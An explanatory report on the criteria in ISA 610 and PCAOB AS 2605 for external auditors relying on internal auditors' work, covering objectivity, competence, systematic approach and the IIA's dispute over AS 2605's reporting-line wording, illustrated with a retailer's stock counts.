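# When External Auditors May Rely on Internal Audit Work: the Criteria in ISA 610 and PCAOB AS 2605

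## What it means to use an internal auditor's work

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Many companies also have internal auditors, who spend the year examining how the company handles its money, stock and records. Some of their work closely resembles what the outside firm will do a few months later, so the firm often has to decide whether it may rely on that work, and under what conditions.

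Two standards largely define what it means to use an internal auditor's work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, issued *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). AS 2605 is part of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which govern audits of US public companies. Both allow the external auditor to use internal auditors' work within limits that depend partly on the work and partly on the people who did it.

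### What each kind of auditor does

The external auditor is the independent firm that gives the audit opinion and is solely responsible for it. According to *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, the auditor works out where the financial statements are most likely to be seriously wrong, gathers evidence about whether they are, and forms an opinion from that evidence. Most people who need the opinion are outside the company. The PCAOB describes a "fundamental obligation to protect investors" that goes beyond the auditor's relationship with management or the board's audit committee. The opinion gives investors "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

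The internal audit function works for the organisation, giving management and the board assurance and advice on governance, risk management and internal controls. Internal controls are the routines a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as a second signature on large payments. The function's activities, as listed by the IAASB, include testing controls, helping to detect fraud, checking compliance with the law, and reviewing whether operations are efficient. Only some of this work bears on the financial statements. A team with another title, or a contractor, can count as an internal audit function if its activities and its standing in the company are of the right kind. AS 2605 does not cover someone who has the title of internal auditor but does no internal auditing.

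### Evidence, assertions and risk

Audit evidence is all the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion, including information that contradicts management's claims. The auditor needs enough of it, and it has to be relevant and reliable. Gathering more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for poor quality.

Take a retailer whose balance sheet shows $40 million of stock in twenty warehouses. That single figure contains several claims, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB sorts assertions into five categories, and for the retailer they come out roughly like this:

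- Existence: the goods are really in the warehouses.
- Completeness: the records leave no stock out.
- Valuation: $40 million is an appropriate amount for the goods.
- Rights: the retailer owns or controls them.
- Presentation and disclosure: the statements classify and describe the stock properly.

An auditor can test whether goods exist by attending a stock count, watching the warehouse staff at work and recounting some shelves. A count is good evidence of existence but much weaker evidence of value, since a pallet of unsaleable phones counts the same as a pallet of new ones. It may also show nothing about ownership if a supplier has left goods there to be sold on commission. The PCAOB points out that observation covers only the moment of the visit, and that people may work differently when someone is watching.

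The risk of material misstatement is the risk, before the audit, that the financial statements contain an error or fraud large enough to matter to their users. For a particular assertion, it has two parts. Inherent risk is how prone the figure is to error before considering controls (small, expensive watches are easier to lose than gravel). Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Both risks arise from the company, so the auditor can assess them but not change them. The auditor can change detection risk, which is the chance that the audit procedures will miss an existing error.

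Audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated statements, depends on all of these. The PCAOB goes no further than calling it a function of the risk of material misstatement and detection risk. Textbooks often write the relation as a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The higher the risk that an assertion is misstated, the more evidence the auditor has to get. Suppose a firm will accept an audit risk of 5%. If it puts the risk of misstatement at 50%, it must hold detection risk down to 10%. If it puts the risk of misstatement at 20%, it can accept a detection risk of 25%. These numbers are made up, and auditors rarely have figures this precise.

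Internal auditors' work can supply some of that evidence, but two of the PCAOB's general rules about reliability count against it. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence that the external auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand. An internal auditor's record of a stock count comes from inside the company and reaches the external auditor second-hand. It may still be sound, but the external auditor needs some reason to think so.

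### Three ways to involve internal audit

The first way is to treat the internal auditors as a source of information. An internal auditor may tell the external auditor that two of the retailer's warehouses have had trouble with their counts all year, and the external auditor then plans to look harder at those two. Where a company has an internal audit function, the international standards require the external auditor to find out what the function does and where it stands in the organisation, and to talk to its people. The PCAOB likewise expects the auditor to understand the function well enough to identify the activities that matter for planning the audit. In its example, the external auditor can read the internal auditors' flowchart of a new computerised sales system to learn how the controls fit together.

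In the second way, which is the subject here, the internal auditors have already done work for their own purposes. The external auditor uses the results as part of the audit evidence and does less work, or different work, as a result. The IAASB calls this "partial substitution" for evidence that the external auditor would otherwise obtain directly, and it lists observing inventory counts among the kinds of work that can be used. Suppose the retailer's internal auditors attended the counts at eight of the twenty warehouses. The external auditor, who had planned to visit ten, might now visit six, including some that the internal auditors attended and some that they didn't. Or the external auditor might still visit ten, but on different dates. The PCAOB gives much the same example and adds that the external auditor may be able to write to fewer customers to confirm their debts.

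The third way is direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out procedures for the external auditor, who directs, supervises and reviews their work. For example, the external auditor would decide which warehouse to visit and what to check there, then send an internal auditor to do it. Some countries forbid this, including Australia, according to its standard-setter, the AUASB. Direct assistance has its own rules and is not the focus of the rest of this report.

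The second and third ways differ in who was in charge of the work. An external auditor who supervises a procedure can correct it as it happens. When internal auditors planned and finished the work months earlier for a different reader, the external auditor can only judge the people and the results, and then fill the gaps.

### Independence and objectivity

Independence is freedom from ties to the audited company. External auditors must be independent "both in fact and in appearance", in the PCAOB's words, so a firm can fail the requirement just because a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt its impartiality. Internal auditors cannot meet this requirement. According to the IAASB, neither the internal audit function nor the people in it are independent of the company in the way an external auditor must be.

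Internal auditors can be objective, meaning they can do the work without allowing bias, conflict of interest or the undue influence of others to override their professional judgment. For example, an internal auditor can be objective about a warehouse she has never run and whose manager has no say over her pay, even though the retailer that owns it pays her salary.

Internal auditors also call themselves independent, which can be confusing because they use the word in a different sense from external auditors. The IIA (the Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body) describes "complete independence from management" as the defining characteristic of internal audit, and holds that the function must report directly to the governing body for that reason. The institute's standards require internal auditors to be independent of the activities they audit, and a footnote to the PCAOB's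 AS 2605 distinguishes this from the independence of the external auditor. Both uses of the word are reasonable. Reporting to the board may protect an internal auditor from the finance director, but she still isn't independent of the company, because the board is part of it.

Independence and objectivity are still connected. The PCAOB's test for whether an external auditor has lost independence is whether the auditor is capable of "objective and impartial judgment". On this reading, independence is a structural safeguard for objectivity, and internal auditors lack it. Anyone who wants to rely on their objectivity has to look for other things that might support it, such as their reporting line. Their objectivity will usually be a matter of degree, and the IAASB allows that objectivity can be viewed as a continuum.

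### Why the external auditor needs criteria

The external auditor has sole responsibility for the opinion, and using internal auditors' work does not reduce it. Under the PCAOB's standards, a lead accounting firm can sometimes divide responsibility with a second firm involved in the audit, but it can never share responsibility with internal auditors. If the retailer's stock turns out not to exist, the external auditor is still responsible for the opinion, even if the internal auditors had counted the stock.

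The firm that signs the opinion would then be relying on evidence from people who work for the company it is auditing and who are not responsible for the opinion. It also has a reason to rely on them too much, since using their finished work is cheaper than doing its own. The IAASB presents its requirements as a response to both the external auditor's responsibility for the opinion and the internal auditors' lack of independence. The requirements set the conditions for using internal auditors' work and how much the external auditor must do to check it, with the stated aim of preventing "over or undue use".

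The criteria only restrict the use of internal audit's work. ISA 610 does not oblige the external auditor to use that work to reduce its own procedures, however good the internal audit function is. Under AS 2605, the auditor may find some of the internal auditors' activities relevant and still conclude that considering them further would not be efficient. Neither standard entitles a company that has spent heavily on internal audit to a smaller external audit.

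### Which standard applies

ISA 610 (Revised 2013) applies where auditors work under the international standards, often through a national edition. Hong Kong's edition, the HKICPA's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2024), keeps the original's paragraph numbers and nearly all its wording. The United Kingdom's edition is the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 610* (2025).

In the United States, the standard that governs the use of internal auditors' work depends on the company being audited. AS 2605 applies to audits under PCAOB standards, which cover public companies, other issuers of securities and broker-dealers. If the audit firm also audits the company's internal control over financial reporting, the PCAOB refers it to passages in AS 2201 on using other people's work to test controls. Most other US audits follow AU-C 610, part of the standards of the American Institute of Certified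 Public Accountants, which the AICPA (2026) describes as applying to "nonissuers". The Journal of Accountancy reported when AU-C 610 came out that the institute had based it on ISA 610. A private American company may therefore be audited under rules closer to ISA 610 than to AS 2605.

### The order of decisions

Whichever text applies, the external auditor faces roughly the same decisions in roughly the same order.

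1. Is the work relevant? A review of how fast the retailer's warehouses ship their orders may be useful to management and of no use in auditing the stock figure. The count is relevant.
2. Does the function pass the tests? These are objectivity, competence and, in the international text, a systematic and disciplined approach. Under ISA 610 a function that fails any one of them is out, and the external auditor may use none of its work.
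3. How much of the work can the external auditor use? Less where the procedures call for more judgment or the risk of material misstatement is higher. The strength of the function counts here as well, so a bare pass buys less than a good one.
4. What must the external auditor keep? All the significant judgments, meaning the decisions on which the opinion turns. Internal auditors may have counted the unsaleable phones, but the external auditor decides whether the retailer has written down their value by enough.
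5. Does the work hold up? The external auditor reads the internal auditors' reports, examines the work behind them and tests some of it. Under ISA 610 this has to include reperformance, which means repeating some of the procedures.

The steps are less strictly ordered in practice than a numbered list suggests. Under ISA 610, the external auditor considers relevance twice, first when asking whether the function's activities matter to the audit, and again, after the function has passed the tests, when comparing particular pieces of work with the audit plan. The last step can also overturn the conclusions of earlier ones. The IAASB requires the external auditor, after checking the work, to ask whether the original assessment of the function and the planned extent of reliance are still appropriate. If recounts at two warehouses differ badly from the internal auditors' figures, the external auditor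 has to reconsider whether to use their figures for the other six.

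## Objectivity and how it is judged

Suppose one of the retailer's internal auditors recounts the stock in a warehouse and finds $300,000 of it missing. The objectivity test is whether she can report that loss as she found it, given that the retailer employs her.

Under the IAASB's definition, bias, a conflict of interest or undue influence from others could compromise an internal auditor's objectivity. Suppose she is reporting a loss at a warehouse. Bias might lead her to blame the scanner because she thinks highly of the warehouse manager. She would have a conflict of interest if the loss cost her a bonus. The finance director might exert undue influence by telling her to leave the loss out of her report until after the year end.

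The American standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, defines objectivity more briefly, as the ability to perform the assigned tasks "impartially and with intellectual honesty". It refers external auditors to the factors in AS 2605 when they assess internal auditors. Both definitions concern particular tasks, so a person can be objective about one task and not another. For example, an internal auditor may be able to count televisions objectively but not to review the scheme that sets her own pay.

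### Judging the structure

External auditors can't directly observe internal auditors' ability to work objectively, and asking internal auditors whether they are honest reveals little. Under paragraph 15(a) of ISA 610, external auditors instead evaluate how far the internal audit function's "organizational status and relevant policies and procedures" support the internal auditors' objectivity. The PCAOB focuses first on the individual but takes a similar approach, since the external auditor looks for factors that inhibit or promote that person's ability to work objectively.

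One advantage of judging objectivity by structure rather than character is that reporting lines, contracts and committee minutes leave records. A structure also usually outlasts the people in it. But the test can reject honest work and accept work that isn't objective. A stubborn internal auditor may report honestly to a finance director who dislikes every finding, and the external auditor will still have to reject her work if nothing in the structure protects her. A timid one may soften her reports even though the audit committee hired her and would back her.

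Accepting internal audit work whose findings have been softened is worse than rejecting honest work, which costs money because the external auditor has to do it again. The structural test alone won't catch softened findings, but the external auditor's later checks on the finished work may. The IAASB expects those checks to help in evaluating "the objectivity with which it has been performed". For example, the working papers may show $300,000 missing where the report mentions minor differences.

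The external auditor looks more closely at individuals when internal auditors provide direct assistance, and must ask them about interests and relationships that might threaten their objectivity.

### Pressure from above

Several of the factors concern people with power over the internal auditors. The reporting line probably matters most, because whoever receives the findings can suppress them. Under ISA 610, the external auditor considers whether the internal audit function reports to those charged with governance (usually the board or its audit committee) or to an officer with appropriate authority. If it reports to management, the external auditor considers whether it also has direct access to those charged with governance. That access lets internal auditors raise findings that a manager has withheld.

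The factors in AS 2605 come from an older text, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, which first applied to audits of periods ending after 15 December 1991. Under paragraph .10, the external auditor considers whether the head of internal audit reports to an officer senior enough to ensure "broad audit coverage" and proper action on the findings. Coverage matters because someone else could keep even a scrupulous internal auditor from visiting the warehouse with the worst problems.

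The same paragraph includes whether the internal auditor has direct access, and reports regularly, to the board, the audit committee or the owner-manager. The owner-manager is an odd choice because reporting to this person protects the internal auditor from everyone else in the business, but not from the owner-manager, who has the most influence over the accounts.

Direct access to the audit committee is of little use to the head of internal audit if the finance director can dismiss her for using it. Both standards therefore treat oversight of employment decisions by the board or its committee as a factor in judging objectivity, and ISA 610 gives the remuneration policy as an example. Oversight could mean that the committee chooses the head of internal audit itself or only that it approves a list of salaries once a year with little scrutiny, and the external auditor needs to know which.

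ISA 610 also includes any restrictions that management or the board places on the function, for example on what it may tell the external auditor. With such restrictions, the external auditor may receive honest work that leaves out awkward findings. This is the only factor on the IAASB's list in which the board is a possible source of the problem rather than a protection against it.

### Ties to the area under audit

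An internal auditor may also be involved in what she audits. If she approves stock write-offs and later audits them, she is reviewing her own decisions. Under ISA 610, the external auditor therefore considers whether the internal audit function is free of conflicting responsibilities, such as managerial or operational duties. The IAASB would not ordinarily treat people who have such duties outside the function as part of an internal audit function. Its example is an owner-manager who monitors the company's controls. His monitoring may be useful, but the external auditor has to test it as one of the company's controls.

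Under AS 2605, the external auditor looks for policies that stop internal auditors from auditing areas where their relatives hold important or audit-sensitive positions, where they recently worked themselves, or where they are due to work after leaving internal audit. An internal auditor who has just left the warehouses may be reluctant to find fault with procedures she helped to run, and one who is about to move there would be auditing her future manager.

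ISA 610 mentions family ties only in connection with direct assistance. But a company's rules about relatives seem to be among the "relevant policies and procedures" that the external auditor evaluates even when there is no direct assistance.

ISA 610's list of factors includes whether internal auditors belong to professional bodies that bind them to standards on objectivity, or whether the company's own policies achieve the same thing. Membership gives an internal auditor a reason from outside the company to refuse an improper instruction, and perhaps a credential to lose if she complies. It is probably the weakest protection on the list, because a professional body is unlikely to hear about a softened report unless somebody complains.

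Companies can write good policies and then ignore them, so under AS 2605 the external auditor considers whether to test that the factors work in practice. Under the standard, the amount of testing depends on how much the internal auditors' work is meant to affect the audit. For the retailer, the external auditor might compare the rule on job moves with the list of who attended the eight warehouse counts, and check minutes to see whether the head of internal audit ever met the audit committee without management present.

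The external auditor also usually draws on past experience with the internal audit function, discussions with management and any recent external quality review. Management's account warrants some caution, since pressure on the internal auditors would often come from management.

### When internal audit reports to management

External auditors weigh these factors individually and together because, according to the IAASB, a single factor often isn't enough to rule out using an internal audit function's work. However, the IAASB gives organisational status particular importance. Under paragraph A13, reporting to management is a significant threat to objectivity unless other factors together provide enough safeguards to reduce the threat to an acceptable level.

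The external auditor therefore starts with the threat to objectivity and looks for safeguards against it. Suppose the retailer's head of internal audit reports to the chief operating officer, who runs the warehouses. The external auditor would want to know whether the audit committee controls her appointment and pay, whether she can take findings to the committee without the operating officer's permission, and whether anyone edits her reports before the committee sees them. If the committee sets her pay and reads her unedited reports, the operating officer can do little to pressure her. The threat is barely reduced if her only safeguards are a professional membership and a written right to telephone the committee's chair that she has never used.

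ISA 610 has no points system for judging objectivity and doesn't define an "acceptable level" of it. It also cites no research on how strongly each factor affects internal auditors' judgments. Two careful firms could therefore disagree about whether the same internal audit function is objective enough. If the safeguards fall short, the external auditor can't use any of the function's work, however skilled its staff are.

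### When the external auditor's firm did the internal audit

Some companies outsource internal audit, and the contractor may be an accounting firm. If that firm also does the external audit, it will be evaluating its own work. Paragraph A14 describes this as a self-review threat, following the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA).

The threat arises when the firm agrees to provide internal audit services to an audit client and will use the results in the audit. The IAASB is concerned that the audit team may not evaluate those results properly, or may be less sceptical of them than it would be of work by people outside the firm.

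The factors in A7 don't resolve this doubt, because it concerns the external auditor's objectivity. The people who counted the stock may report to the audit committee and have no relatives working in the warehouses. To reject the count, the audit team would still have to conclude that its own colleagues had counted badly and explain that to a client who paid the firm for the work.

When the IAASB issued ISA 610 in 2013, the IESBA Code prohibited audit firms from providing internal audit services to their audit clients in some circumstances and allowed it with safeguards in others. The code has since become stricter for public interest entities, which include listed companies. A firm may not provide internal audit services to such a client if they might create a self-review threat to its audit. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibited a public company's audit firm from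 providing it with internal audit outsourcing.

### Four difficult arrangements

Under ISA 610, a head of internal audit who reports to the chief finance officer faces a significant threat to her objectivity, even if she meets the audit committee alone every quarter. The private meetings are one safeguard, but they are less useful if the finance officer sets her pay and decides which audits she carries out, because she may then bring the committee no critical findings.

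The same arrangement looks better under AS 2605 in one respect, because a finance officer is senior enough to get her into every warehouse. But his seniority doesn't help when she ought to question his own work. He may have no particular stake in whether a warehouse holds 900 phones or 1,000, but a large one in how much the company writes off for phones it can't sell. An external auditor could reasonably trust her on the count and be much warier of her review of the write-down. Both definitions allow this distinction because they concern the ability to do particular tasks.

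Bonuses that depend on profit are harder to judge. Missing stock reduces profit by roughly its value, so an internal auditor who reports it can reduce her own bonus, by an amount that depends on the scheme. If she gets 0.01% of profit, reporting the missing $300,000 costs her $30. If she gets $15,000 once profit reaches $20 million, and profit stands at $20.2 million before the recount, reporting the loss costs her the whole $15,000. Everyone else on the scheme also loses their bonus, and they will know who found the shortage.

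A profit bonus for internal auditors is a conflict of interest on any ordinary reading of the definition of objectivity, but the listed factors address it less directly. ISA 610's factor on pay concerns who oversees the policy, and an audit committee might approve such a bonus. The IAASB's guidance on direct assistance lists significant financial interests in the company as a threat, but excludes pay on terms consistent with those of other employees at a similar level.

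The exception makes sense for the $30 bonus but is much less convincing for the $15,000 one, where the incentive is still large even though everybody has the same terms. An external auditor who went back to the definition would want to know how close profit was to the target when the internal auditors did their count.

Some companies move staff through internal audit for a couple of years and then back into the business. The policies listed in AS 2605 work well when the destination is known, because the company can send someone else to audit that department. They work less well for an auditor who expects to return to operations but doesn't yet know where, since any manager she audits might later decide whether to take her on. AS 2605 also doesn't define how long a past posting counts as recent. ISA 610 doesn't mention rotation among its factors, but a career that depends on the goodwill of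 the people under audit is still a potential conflict of interest. A permanent head of internal audit who assigns the work and reviews the reports would help, but a head who is also on rotation has the same potential conflict.

An outsourced internal audit function has some advantages in objectivity over an in-house one. The contractor's staff don't expect to run one of the retailer's warehouses, and they are less likely to be friends with the warehouse managers.

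If the finance director chose the internal audit contractor and can decline to renew its contract, he has much the same hold over it as he would over an employee whose pay he sets. The external auditor would need to find out who appoints the firm, who sets the scope of its work, and whether it can speak freely to the audit committee and the external auditor. A contractor that answers to the audit committee on these matters may be better protected than an in-house team under the finance director.

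### The dispute over the reporting line in AS 2605

The IIA accepts that external auditors should assess internal auditors' objectivity, but in *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605 IIA Perspective and Recommendations* it objects to how paragraph .10 of AS 2605 portrays the profession. In the IIA's view, the paragraph implies that internal auditors report directly to management and suggests that their dealings with the board may be limited to regular reports. Neither is consistent with the direct line to the board that the IIA's standards require.

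Under the institute's proposed wording, the external auditor would first consider whether the head of internal audit has direct access to the governing body and reports to it. The proposal would delete the word "regularly." It would move the reference to a company officer second and add the word "administratively," so that the auditor considers whether the head of internal audit "administratively reports" to an officer of sufficient status. The institute uses "administrative" to mean matters such as expense claims and leave.

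The IIA repeated the request in *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), a letter of 7 August to the PCAOB. The institute asked for objectivity criteria that reflect a direct "functional" reporting relationship with the board, meaning one that covers the substance of the audit work. It has also proposed, more broadly, that external auditors measure internal audit functions against the institute's standards.

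The IIA's criticism of the order is reasonable. Paragraph .10 of AS 2605 begins with the reporting line to a company officer without indicating that this might be a problem, whereas ISA 610 treats reporting to management as a significant threat from the start. An external auditor who read only AS 2605 could think that reporting to a senior executive counts in the internal audit function's favour.

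The argument for leaving the paragraph unchanged is that external auditors have to assess internal audit functions as they find them. The IAASB notes that the status, authority and accountability of these functions "vary widely". *IIA Comments in Response to PCAOB Request for Public Comment* (May 2026) also allows for this variation, because it describes independence from management as a feature of a "properly structured" internal audit function. Some functions aren't properly structured, and the test exists largely to identify them. A paragraph that assumed proper structure could make them harder to spot.

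The strength of this objection depends on the wording. The institute's version keeps the word "whether", so an external auditor would still notice an internal audit function that had no reporting line to the board. The problem is the word "administratively", which treats the reporting line to management as a matter of expenses and leave. Some heads of internal audit may report to the board but also take real direction from the finance director on what to audit, and the proposed text does not clearly cover them.

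The proposed wording also doesn't quite fit the IIA's own explanation. The IIA says the administrative reporting line has no material effect on internal audit's strategy or services, yet the wording relies on the officer's status to ensure broad coverage and action on the findings. An officer who only handled administrative tasks, such as approving holidays, wouldn't need that status.

The institute argues mainly from its own standards and offers no evidence that internal auditors with a direct line to the board reach better judgments. It may still be right about the reporting line, and the IAASB's list of factors tends to support its view. But paragraph A13 of ISA 610 seems a better model than the proposed rewording, because it identifies reporting to management as a threat while leaving the external auditor to find out what the reporting line is and what might offset that threat. The August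 letter itself recommends ISA 610 as a "ready benchmark" for a new AS 2605.

A revision of AS 2605 does not appear close. CPA Practice Advisor's *Here’s What’s On the Updated PCAOB Standard-Setting, Rulemaking Agendas* (2024) listed possible updates to the standard among the PCAOB's projects. The current agenda, in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has no project on AS 2605, although the board may add more of its older standards later. External auditors of US public companies still use the 2003 list of objectivity criteria, which begins with the internal auditor's reporting line to a company officer.

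## Competence and a systematic, disciplined approach

External auditors assess the internal audit function's competence as well as its objectivity, because an internal auditor who is free to report whatever she finds may still overlook $300,000 of missing stock if she doesn't know how to run a recount. Under ISA 610, they also assess whether the function applies a "systematic and disciplined approach" to planning, carrying out and checking its work.

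### What competence means

The IAASB defines a competent internal audit function as one that has and maintains the knowledge and skills to perform its assigned tasks diligently and in line with professional standards. AS 2201 has a similar definition but applies it to the person who did the work, who needs enough understanding, knowledge and skill to perform the assigned tasks ably.

The two definitions usually lead to the same answer, but they can lead to different ones when a strong function assigns work to a weak member. Suppose the retailer has five experienced internal auditors and one who joined last month. The function as a whole is competent by any ordinary standard, but if the new recruit attended one of the warehouse counts alone, the external auditor has little reason to trust that count. An external auditor who applies ISA 610 would have to discover this by asking how the function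 assigns and supervises its staff.

### The factors

The IAASB's first factor is whether the internal audit function has enough resources for the company's size and the nature of its operations. For example, if the retailer held eight counts on the same morning and has six internal auditors, at least two of those counts had no internal auditor present throughout, even if the attendance sheets show otherwise.

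The next factor is whether the company has policies for hiring, training and assigning internal auditors. Assignment is easy to neglect, and a function that employs the right person for a job can still assign someone less suitable.

The IAASB lists proficiency in auditing separately from knowledge of the company's financial reporting and its industry, and internal auditors make different mistakes depending on which they lack. A former warehouse manager may know how stock goes missing but recount only the shelves nearest the door, so that her sample reveals little about the rest of the building. A newly qualified accountant may choose a good sample without realising that the pallets by the loading bay belong to a supplier.

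Both standards mention professional qualifications. Under ISA 610, the external auditor may consider whether internal auditors hold a relevant designation and whether they belong to professional bodies that require continuing education. The best-known designation is the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA), which more than 220,000 people have earned, according to the IIA. A certificate is easy to verify, but it reflects a general examination in internal auditing, which may have had little to do with the work the external auditor wants to use.

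The PCAOB's list in paragraph .09 of AS 2605 also covers education, experience, certification and assignment. It adds the quality of the internal auditors' working papers, reports and recommendations, which the IAASB's list of competence factors omits. This seems a real advantage, because qualifications and training budgets are only reasons to expect good work. An external auditor will probably learn more about the team by reading three of last year's files than by reading its CVs.

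### Strong in IT, weak in valuation

Suppose most of the retailer's internal auditors come from IT. They test who can change quantities in the stock system, whether all the scanner data reaches the accounts, and whether the system blocks a write-off that lacks a second approval. They are well qualified for this work and do it well, but none of them has worked on valuing stock.

The retailer holds 10,000 phones that cost $200 each. Accounting rules generally don't let a company value stock at more than it expects to receive from selling it, after selling costs. Management expects to sell the phones for $150 each and to spend $10 on each sale, so it values them at $140 and writes off $60 a phone, or $600,000. The internal auditors can confirm that the system shows 10,000 phones, that they cost $200 each and that the multiplication is right. They can't tell whether $150 is a realistic price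 for a phone that a newer model will replace in March. If the realistic price is $120, the write-off should be $900,000.

The team is competent for only part of the assignment. The external auditor could sensibly use its work on the quantities, the original cost and the calculation, and examine the selling price without relying on the team.

Under ISA 610, external auditors may not use any work from an internal audit function that lacks "sufficient competence", so it matters what the competence has to be sufficient for. Because the IAASB's definition refers to assigned tasks, the most natural reading is that a weakness in valuation doesn't rule out using the work of a retailer's internal auditors on system access. If the retailer has never asked them to review valuations, the weakness hardly matters. It would be more worrying if the head of internal audit regularly gave valuation reviews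 to people who couldn't do them, because she might be misjudging other assignments too.

AS 2605 links competence to the task more directly. Under paragraph .08, the external auditor assesses competence in light of the intended effect of the internal auditors' work on the audit. A team whose work will replace two warehouse visits needs a different level of skill from one whose work will support the valuation of the whole stock.

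IIA Nederland's *The PCAOB monitores compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* quotes a PCAOB finding that, in some audits under that standard, which later became AS 2201, the auditors had done little or nothing to assess other people's competence "relative to the task being performed". The finding also covered company staff outside internal audit, because AS 2201 allows auditors to use their work too.

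### A systematic and disciplined approach

Under the third test, in paragraph 15(c) of ISA 610, the external auditor evaluates whether the internal audit function applies a systematic and disciplined approach, "including quality control". According to the IAASB, this approach covers planning, performing, supervising, reviewing and documenting the function's activities.

Paragraph A11 gives two groups of factors. The first is whether the function has documented procedures or guidance on matters such as risk assessment, work programmes, documentation and reporting, and whether these are adequate and in use. Use matters because a company can have an audit manual that its internal auditors don't follow. The amount of documentation needed depends on the company's size and circumstances, so a two-person team needs less than a bank's internal audit function.

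The second group concerns quality control, the function's arrangements for checking its own work. The IAASB suggests modelling these arrangements on its own quality rules for accounting firms, which cover matters such as leadership and staffing, or on the requirements of internal auditors' professional bodies. It adds that these bodies may require periodic external quality assessments, in which a qualified outsider reviews the function.

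For the retailer's stock counts, an internal audit function with a systematic, disciplined approach would have a written method for choosing warehouses by risk, a rule for how many shelves to recount, and a standard way of recording differences. A second internal auditor would review each file before the report went out. Someone would also occasionally recheck a few finished files to see whether the reviews were catching mistakes.

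The wording of the test probably comes from the internal audit profession. *Standards Update Mapping old to new* reproduces the IIA's earlier definition of internal auditing, which refers to "a systematic, disciplined approach" to evaluating and improving risk management, control and governance. If so, the external auditor is checking whether the function works the way its own profession claims to work.

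### Why the IAASB added the test

The IAASB's *Proposed International Standards on Auditing* (2010) put forward the three tests as part of a stronger framework for using internal auditors' work. The board had last revised ISA 610 in substance in 1994. Since then, many companies had changed the status and activities of their internal audit functions, and some people thought external auditors were relying too much on internal auditors' work. When it issued the revised standard, the IAASB (2012) again noted as background that internal auditing standards and practices "have continued to develop".

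In the 2010 draft, the IAASB gave its reason for the third test. An external auditor who wants to rely on an ordinary company control has to test that control. For an internal audit function, the IAASB wanted the external auditor to gather enough evidence about "the internal audit function as a whole" without testing every piece of its work. It needed a reason to treat the function differently from other controls, and the systematic and disciplined approach was that reason.

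The reasoning holds up fairly well. An external auditor who examines three of the retailer's eight files learns something about the other five if the internal auditors follow the same method at every count and somebody reviews each file to the same standard. If each internal auditor works in her own way and nobody reviews the result, the external auditor learns from three good files only that those three counts went well.

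But a mistake in the method can affect every count. If the written procedure tells internal auditors to recount only the goods on the lower shelves, all eight counts will miss the higher shelves, and the reviewers will approve every file because it follows the procedure. This is presumably why paragraph A11 refers to the adequacy of the procedures as well as their existence.

The test became stricter between the draft and the final standard. In 2010, the IAASB mentioned only low objectivity and low competence as reasons the external auditor could use none of the function's work. Paragraph 16(c) of the 2013 standard also bars using the work if the function lacks a systematic and disciplined approach.

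### Internal audit or a company control?

Many people in a company check things, but only some of them are internal auditors. The retailer's four-person compliance team visits every warehouse each month with a forty-item checklist. They check that the fire doors open, that the count sheets are in a locked cabinet, and that every stock write-off above $1,000 has two signatures. The last check overlaps with the internal auditors' own tests of write-offs.

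The team reports to the company's chief lawyer, has no part in running the warehouses and knows its checklist thoroughly, so we can assume it is objective and competent. But it lacks most of what the third test requires. Its members visit every warehouse in the same way regardless of risk, and they keep no record apart from the ticks. Nobody reviews a completed checklist or repeats a visit to see whether the ticks were right.

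Paragraph 10 of ISA 610 covers people who perform procedures similar to internal audit's. If their function lacks any one of objectivity, competence or a systematic approach that includes quality control, the external auditor treats their procedures as internal controls.

The difference affects how the external auditor can use the results. Suppose the internal auditors examined 60 write-offs and found two signatures on each. After assessing the function and repeating some of the tests, the external auditor could use that result as part of the evidence about write-offs. If the compliance team checked the same 60 write-offs, the external auditor would treat the check as part of the company's system for catching unapproved write-offs. The external auditor would then test whether the team made its visits every month, whether it noticed write-offs with only one signature, and whether anyone acted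 on them.

The compliance team's work can still reduce the external audit. If the control works, control risk is lower and the external auditor may need less evidence from other procedures. For a single checklist item, testing the control may take about as much effort as relying on an internal audit function. Relying on internal audit takes less effort when the external auditor wants to use many kinds of work, because one assessment of the function supports all of them, while each of the compliance team's checks is a separate control to test.

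Under paragraph A2, a team's title doesn't determine whether it counts as an internal audit function, so renaming the compliance team "Internal Assurance" would make no difference. But if the team started to plan its visits by risk, keep proper working papers and review its own files, the external auditor could use its relevant work, even if the team were still called "Compliance".

Paragraph A3 ordinarily excludes people with operational duties from internal audit, however disciplined their method. The retailer's stock controller reconciles the warehouse records to the accounts every week, using a written procedure, and the finance manager reviews the result. Her method may be more disciplined than the internal auditors', but she runs part of the process she is checking, so her reconciliation is a control rather than internal audit work. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions,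 although the IAASB gives no example of one.

### Where AS 2605 puts the same material

AS 2605 has only two tests, objectivity and competence. It still includes most of what ISA 610 puts in its third test, a systematic and disciplined approach, mainly as evidence of competence under paragraph .09.

| What the external auditor considers | ISA 610 | AS 2605 |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures and work programmes | Third test | Competence |
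| Supervision and review | Third test | Competence |
| Documentation of the work | Third test | Competence |
| Quality control over the function's work | Third test | No separate factor, though competence includes how the company evaluates internal auditors' performance |
| External quality assessment | Third test, as something professional bodies may require | A source of information on both competence and objectivity |

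Paragraph .11 of AS 2605 mentions external reviews with the qualification "if performed", so a function without one can still pass. The same paragraph allows the external auditor to use professional internal auditing standards as criteria. A footnote names two bodies that have written such standards, the IIA and the General Accounting Office, a federal audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office.

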